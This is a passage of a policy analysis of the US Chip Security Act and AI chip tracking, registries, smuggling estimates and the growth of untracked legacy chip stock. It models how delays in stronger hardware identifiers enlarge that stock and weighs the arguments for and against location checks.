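The amendment does not direct Commerce to require location features that need physical changes to hardware. It also leaves out gaming chips and any chip inside the United States. A company could therefore still use straw purchasers to collect chips in American warehouses, as prosecutors allege Gong did, and would face no check under the Act until the chips left the country.

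### Whether the Act creates a registry

None of the three versions creates a registry, because the record of locations and users is optional in all of them. They also do not require companies to report every sale or specify which identifier the record should use.

The June amendment would nevertheless give Commerce much of the legal power it needs to build one. The original bill let Commerce demand information for the record only from companies with an export licence or other authorisation. The amendment extends this to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, distributing, guarding or overseeing an exported chip. In the Johor example, Commerce could ask the data centre's operator as well as the chips' owner, although it might have trouble enforcing the request in Malaysia.

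Anyone who broke these rules would face the same penalties as for other export violations. Rehman thinks the record should be compulsory, partly because it could later help verify a treaty. A compulsory record also seems right for current enforcement, since pings are of little use without a list of where chips should be.

### Status in December 2026

On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to add three chip bills to the defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). One of the three is the Chip Security Act (AIAIAI.FYI, *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts*, 2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December.

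Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported on 8 December, in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, that the House could vote within days. The Senate would also have to pass the bill, and the president sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act has a good chance of becoming law. The negotiators were free to change the June deadlines.

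Shepardson and Freifeld also describe a requirement for Commerce to introduce licences for remote access to AI chips, which location checks do not detect.

### The dispute over tracking

Supporters of the Chip Security Act argue that the United States should not export advanced chips without knowing where they end up. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast said exporters need confidence that the chips "don’t end up in the hands of the Chinese military". *Action Alert* (2026), from the national security lobbying group FDD Action, also presents the Act as a way to detect smuggling. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* adds that Nvidia already offers location monitoring, but customers do not have to use it.

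The Semiconductor Industry Association has called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Foster, a cosponsor of the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him otherwise in private technical discussions, where their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm this, according to Newsroom America.

Foster supports the bill and his account is second-hand, but it has become more believable since Nvidia decided to make its own tracking tool compulsory for some foreign customers. The association's description best fits pings from large numbers of chips, which nobody has tested against determined smugglers. It doesn't fit the Act as a whole, because companies already know how to do audits and inventories, and the June amendment limits Commerce to techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law.

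Some opponents fear that tracking would create a backdoor, a hidden way for someone to control a chip or spy on its user. The original bill gave some basis for this fear by directing Commerce to study ways to change how smuggled chips work. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20 and cited American proposals to track chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

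The June amendment no longer lists that subject for study. It also states that it does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, which would disable a chip remotely, or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. The amendment does not ban such requirements, however, and Commerce may have other powers to impose them.

The Heritage Foundation responds to privacy concerns by arguing that a chip can confirm its location without sending any other data. This is a good answer to fears of spying, but it doesn't address the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's warning that tracking software could contain flaws that attackers could exploit. Independent testing would reduce that risk, and operators of sensitive sites could use inspections instead of the software. The Center also doubts that BIS could interpret a chip's location without knowing more about the server and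 network it belongs to. A register with the server's number, the owner and the expected location would supply much of that context.

Lost sales are the other main worry. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argues in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that Congress should leave the chip bills out of the NDAA to avoid harming the American chip industry. Foreign buyers who dislike American tracking might choose Chinese chips if they can get enough of them. The amendment would let Commerce waive its requirements if they placed too great a burden on American companies and other export-control powers had not dealt with foreign competition. Commerce would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and figures to justify the waiver.

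Supporters also think tracking could increase exports. Both of Huizenga's texts require Commerce to recommend ways to relax export rules for chips with security mechanisms. If Commerce then relaxed the rules, a buyer in Malaysia might accept regular pings in return for faster deliveries. But the texts require only recommendations, so companies would have to pay for tracking before knowing whether the rules would be relaxed.

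### Enforcement within one country and between states

The 400 chips that are not reporting are in Johor, so American investigators need Malaysia's help. In Texas, they could ask a judge for a search warrant, seize the company's records and arrest its directors. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit, with 30 days' notice, to export or re-export advanced American AI chips. Malaysian officials can therefore investigate a missing chip under their own law, even if American officials may not enter the building.

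China has no such reason to help with American export controls. Beijing denounced the plan to add the three bills to the defence bill, calling it a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). If an informant finds chip 4711 in Shenzhen, BIS can punish the companies that let it get there but will probably never recover it.

A treaty would require each government to explain missing chips, but no court could force a government to comply. For example, in 1992, IAEA inspectors found signs that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it had declared. In February 1993, the agency asked to inspect two more sites. North Korea refused and announced the next month that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA referred the case to the UN Security Council, which urged North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions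 at that stage.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have a similar problem, because the United States and China could each veto decisions by the council that oversees it. If 50,000 chips went missing in either country, the other would probably have to respond on its own, for example by stopping chip exports or suspending its own compliance. It would also have to convince its allies that the accusation was true without revealing its spies.

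Weak identifiers make such accusations easier to dismiss. If the United States published a photograph of a serial number from a secret Chinese data centre, China could say that American officials had printed the label themselves. A signature that matched a public key recorded at the factory would be harder to dismiss, although China would still have to trust that Nvidia had not kept a copy of the chip's secret key.

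## What is lost while stronger hardware is delayed

A manufacturer can do much less to improve chips it has already sold than chips it has yet to make. If Nvidia started putting a better-protected key in its chips in 2028, chip 4711 in Johor would still have its original hardware. It would be part of the legacy stock, meaning chips made or sold before a stronger identifier or tracking feature became standard. Every month of delay adds chips to this stock, and they stay in it for the rest of their working lives unless they can be updated.

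Whether a chip counts as legacy depends on the feature. The A100 is a legacy chip for signed identity checks because it lacks the device key that the H100 has. Every AI chip now in use is probably a legacy chip if the feature is a key that can withstand attack by a well-equipped laboratory.

### What an update can reach

Some improvements, such as location checks on the H100, need only new firmware, but others need extra hardware. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart suggest installing a second processor alongside an existing chip to report the chip's location. They also describe flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), in which a secure processor could save snapshots of an AI chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, and technicians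 could then fit it to chips already in use.

The table combines their lead times with what each improvement would require of existing chips.

| Improvement | What existing chips need | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspections | Access to the data centre | None |
| Registration of owners and locations | Reports from owners | Less than a year |
| FlexHEG | A technician to install it | Less than two years, plus installation |
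| Ping-based location checks | New firmware for the H100 and later; the A100 has no suitable key | Two to four years |
| A better-protected key in the silicon | Replacement of the chip | Probably years of research, then a new chip design |

The first two rows need no new technology, so a registry need not wait for stronger hardware. The measures in the other rows reach only chips whose owners install them, a limit that the lead times don't reflect. The owner of a smuggled H100 has no reason to add location checks, and a technician can't fit a secure processor to a server that can't be located.

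New features also spread slowly. The H100 was shipping by October 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, but Nvidia kept selling the previous generation. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about another 193,000 A100s and 93,000 A800s in 2023. None of these chips had the device key that Nvidia was already building into another product. A rule can prevent this by covering every chip sold after a certain date, instead of only new models.

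### A simple model of delay

Suppose the world's installed computing power is 100 units today and doubles every year, and that no chips retire. If a stronger identifier became standard today, the legacy stock would be 100 units. A one-year delay would double it to 200, and a two-year delay would quadruple it to 400. If computing power grows by a factor of g each year and the delay lasts d years:

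legacy stock = starting stock × g^d

Once the identifier is standard, the legacy stock stops growing while the total keeps doubling each year. The legacy share falls to 50% after one year, 25% after two and 12.5% after three. These percentages are the same however long the delay was, so they can make a delay look harmless. After a two-year delay and three more years of growth, the legacy stock is an eighth of the total but still 400 units.

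Real growth has been faster than this. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Total capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year measured. Companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If the stock also grows 2.5-fold a year, it will reach about 50 million by the end of 2026, 125 million a year later and more than 310 million by the end of 2028. At that rate, a two-year delay from now would multiply the legacy stock by about six.

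That is an extrapolation, and growth may slow. Growth was about sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI sees some sign of a further slowdown since 2024, though not a statistically significant one. If growth slowed to a doubling each year, a two-year delay from the end of 2026 would leave a legacy stock of 200 million.

A year's delay can greatly increase the number of chips sold before a registry opens. CNAS proposed a registry in October 2023. Going by Epoch AI's estimates, about 930,000 H100s and H200s were on the market at the end of that year, and about 3.6 million at the end of 2024, almost four times as many.

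### How long the legacy stock lasts

Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of an Nvidia AI chip at three to six years, although its *AI Chip Sales* notes that the exact figure is controversial. The next table shows a scenario in which a stronger identifier becomes standard at the end of 2026, when the stock is 50 million H100-equivalents. In this scenario, the stock grows 2.5 times a year and every chip retires at the same age.

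| Years after the change | Legacy share if no chips retire | Legacy stock if chips last 3 years | Legacy stock if chips last 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50 million | 50 million |
| 1 | 40% | 45 million | 50 million |
| 2 | 16% | 32 million | 49 million |
| 3 | 6.4% | 0 | 47 million |
| 4 | 2.6% | 0 | 42 million |
| 5 | 1.0% | 0 | 30 million |
| 6 | 0.4% | 0 | 0 |

The legacy stock shrinks slowly at first because few of its chips are near retirement when the standard changes. At this rate of growth, 60% of the computing power in use at that point is less than a year old. With six-year lifespans, 94% of the legacy stock is still working after three years, though its share of total computing power has fallen to about 6%.

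Real chips would not all fail at the same age, so the decline would be more gradual. It might also take longer than the table suggests, because a cloud company may retire a chip when newer ones earn more from the same electricity, then sell it to someone who runs it for several more years. A registry that removed chips when their first owner stopped using them would lose track of them just as they became cheap.

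### Why the amount matters more than the share

Suppose someone has 100,000 untracked chips, each delivering 4 × 10^14 operations per second. This is about 40% of an H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. The time they need for a training run of 10^26 operations is:

100,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 4 × 10^19 operations per second

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

That run would be ten times the size at which the EU's AI Act imposes extra duties. The 100,000 chips would make up 0.2% of a world stock of 50 million H100-equivalents, or 0.08% of a stock of 125 million. A registry that covered 99.9% of the larger stock would still miss 125,000 H100-equivalents, which is enough for the run.

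However, such a large cluster would be hard to hide because of the power it uses. At 700 watts each, 100,000 H100s draw 70 megawatts, and Epoch AI estimates that a whole data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips. Smaller numbers of chips are more worrying under a strict treaty. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, and about 80 H100s could perform that many in a year. They would fit in ten servers and need little more than 100 kilowatts.

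Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s were smuggled into China through 2025. That is only about 3% of the world's computing power but roughly a third of China's. Grunewald thinks smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely together provide almost half of China's computing power.

### What people can do with the time

Barnett warns in *The Closing Window* that governments expecting a future ban on advanced AI development may stockpile chips beforehand. Older chips would be especially attractive if newer ones would not run without location verification. A stockpile of 100,000 H100s would cost about $3 billion at $30,000 each. The buyer in the Super Micro case allegedly spent $2.5 billion on servers in two years, so a front company could plausibly buy chips on this scale.

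Owners can also disperse chips. In the Chinese online listings that CNAS examined, sellers who gave a figure claimed an average of about 1,200 chips per listing for servers and 400 for separate cards. One seller told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. If a seller with 1,200 chips fills orders of that size, investigators soon have to find four to six stocks instead of one, and each buyer can divide its chips again.

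Unrecorded resales do the most damage to a future registry, because each one leaves a hole in the ownership history that investigators would later need. Juniewicz found a gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade figures, which suggests that records can also be lost at a border.

These losses appear to be growing quickly. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power rose from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, partly because smugglers switched to more powerful chips. Tighter export controls also increased the incentive to smuggle. Both estimates have wide ranges, but if the medians are about right, the total smuggled since the start of 2024 roughly quadrupled during a one-year delay from the end of 2024.

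### Whether governments could recover lost chips

Barnett's paper rates how reversible various developments would be that could stop governments from restraining AI later. It rates losing track of existing hardware as "difficult" to reverse. Scattering chips among many owners might be effectively irreversible. Hidden facilities would be somewhat easier to deal with, because a government could still declare chips it had concealed, though this would take a lot of political support.

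A government that had honestly registered all its chips would still have to convince its rivals that it had no others, and it might refuse to let them inspect its military data centres. Convincing them becomes harder the longer chips circulate without records, because the government has less paperwork to prove its case.

Barnett considers new production "considerably easier" to track, because so few factories make advanced AI chips. Officials can count new chips as they leave the factory, whereas older ones may have passed through several resellers. But Barnett also rates losing track of new production as difficult to reverse, so the advantage only helps if officials track the chips from the start.

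The ratings are Barnett's judgement, not measurements. The Megaspeed dispute partly supports them, because outsiders still cannot check how many of the missing chips were found.

*The Closing Window* also argues that nobody knows how much untracked hardware would be too much, so governments should act before they find out. This is a good argument for light requirements such as keeping sales records, but a weaker one for burdensome ones, because the same uncertainty could justify almost any restriction at any time.

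In 2023, Shavit argued that manufacturers should add security features soon, so that more chips would have them and engineers would have more chances to find and fix flaws. Customers might want many of the features anyway, to protect expensive models from theft.

### Whether old chips stop mattering

Shavit expected old chips to matter less as new ones became faster, and the sales data support him. According to Epoch AI, older generations of Nvidia chips tend to make up less than half of the company's total computing power about four years after their introduction. By its figures, a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300 in late 2025 bought 2.33 times as much computing power as one spent on an H100 or H200. The price of a $30,000 H100 would have to fall to about $13,000 to match the GB300's computing power per dollar.

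A buyer in China who can't legally get a GB300 has fewer options, and Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. An old chip still performs as many operations per second as it did when new. Its share of the world's computing power falls mainly because other people buy more chips.

Meanwhile, better algorithms let the same chip do more. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at a factor of 3, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. The 100,000 chips in the example could then train it in just over three days, or 11,000 of them could do it in about a month.

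How much old chips matter depends on the registry's purpose. If the United States wants its companies to stay ahead of China's, old chips matter less over time, because American companies also benefit from better algorithms and have newer hardware. If a treaty aims to stop anyone from building a model above a fixed level of danger, an old chip can become more dangerous each year until it breaks.

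### Whether early features would be secure enough

Manufacturers who rush a security feature may get it wrong, for example by leaving a chip's key easy to steal. If the flaw is in the silicon, the new chips become a second legacy stock, and officials may trust them more than they should.

Waiting for a perfect feature is usually worse than starting with an imperfect one. Suppose Nvidia and its competitors could introduce a flawed version at the end of 2026 and a secure version a year later. By the end of 2027, about 125 million H100-equivalents would lack the secure version, whether or not the companies had introduced the flawed one. If they had, 75 million of those would at least have a feature that a smuggler must spend time and money to defeat.

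This reasoning fails if work on the flawed version delays the secure one, or if the flaw lets attackers into honest owners' systems. It also depends on what the feature does. Barnett wants the next generation of chips to have location checks that owners cannot turn off, so that a chip works only if it can prove where it is. A bug in such a check could shut down an entire data centre whose owner had broken no rules. Manufacturers could reduce this risk by having chips only report their location at first, and making them depend on the check to operate only after the reports had proved reliable.

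### Whether announcing a date prompts stockpiling

Anyone who wants untraceable chips has a reason to buy them before new requirements begin. The Chip Security Act, as drafted in June, would give them a year to do so. If the world's computing power keeps growing 2.5 times a year, chips sold during that year would provide 60% of the total by the end of the year. However, the Act would cover only exports.

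There is little direct evidence of how strong this effect would be. Epoch AI's sales estimates can't show whether Chinese buyers stocked up on Nvidia's H800 before the United States banned it in October 2023, because they assume that chips made for China had a roughly constant share of sales. Epoch AI reports that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, which would limit a rush to buy. Early orders would mostly change who received the chips, not how many existed, but that could still be harmful if chips went to front companies instead of large cloud companies.

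A government can weaken the incentive to stockpile by requiring sellers to register chips from the day it announces the hardware deadline. Companies could still stockpile chips without the new feature, but each chip would have a recorded buyer and destination. Officials could also look for companies whose orders rose sharply before the deadline without matching growth in their data centres.

### Registering chips now and upgrading the records later

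Until stronger hardware is available, a registry can record chips by whatever identifiers they have and add stronger ones later. This could start quickly because ownership is concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the AI computing power that Epoch AI tracked at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These five companies could use their existing inventories to register most of it.

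Those five are also among the owners least likely to smuggle, so most of the benefit would have to come from the other 29%. That share was nearly 6 million H100-equivalents at the time, and its owners included many smaller companies. Barnett suggests limiting direct sales to small buyers and encouraging them to rent computing power from large data centres, which would make them easier to track. But small buyers would then depend on a few cloud companies, and officials would need to know more about who was renting.

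Even a weak registry could reduce losses while engineers develop better hardware. Suppose that 3% of computing power disappears when nobody keeps records, about the share that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had moved to China by the end of 2025. Of the 75 million H100-equivalents that companies might buy in 2027, more than 2 million would go missing. A registry that prevented half of these losses would keep track of over 1 million H100-equivalents. Half is only an assumption, but preventing even a twentieth of the losses would keep track of more computing power than the 100,000 chips in the training example provide.

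The upgrade could make an earlier fraud permanent. Suppose the owner in Johor ships chip 4711 to Shenzhen in 2027 and puts its label on an older H100. In 2028 the registry asks owners to submit their chips' public keys, and the owner submits the older chip's key under the number 4711. The substitute will then pass every signature check.

For the H100 and later models, the registry can avoid this by getting the keys from Nvidia, if the company can match each key to a serial number. The substitute in Johor would then sign with the wrong key. Nvidia should supply the keys of new chips at the time of sale, before an owner can swap anything.

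A100s would take much more work. An inspector would have to read each chip's fused ID and compare it with factory records, assuming Nvidia and TSMC made both available. At ten minutes per chip, checking the nearly 900,000 A100s that Nvidia sold in 2022 and 2023 would take 150,000 hours, or a year's work for 75 inspectors, not counting travel. Since these chips are ageing, inspectors would do better to start with large clusters and owners who had missed a report, and leave many of the rest to random checks.

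A registry also takes time to set up. At current growth, the world's stock increases by about 4 million H100-equivalents each month, and some of those chips will change hands before anyone records the first buyer. Better hardware could later confirm a registered chip's identity, but it could not reconstruct earlier sales that went unrecorded.

Governments might treat weak registration as good enough and stop paying for anything better. They could guard against this by making old identifiers more burdensome to keep, for example by inspecting chips more often if they lack a device key. Owners would then have a reason to accept upgrades or replace the chips, and the registry would show how many chips still had old identifiers.
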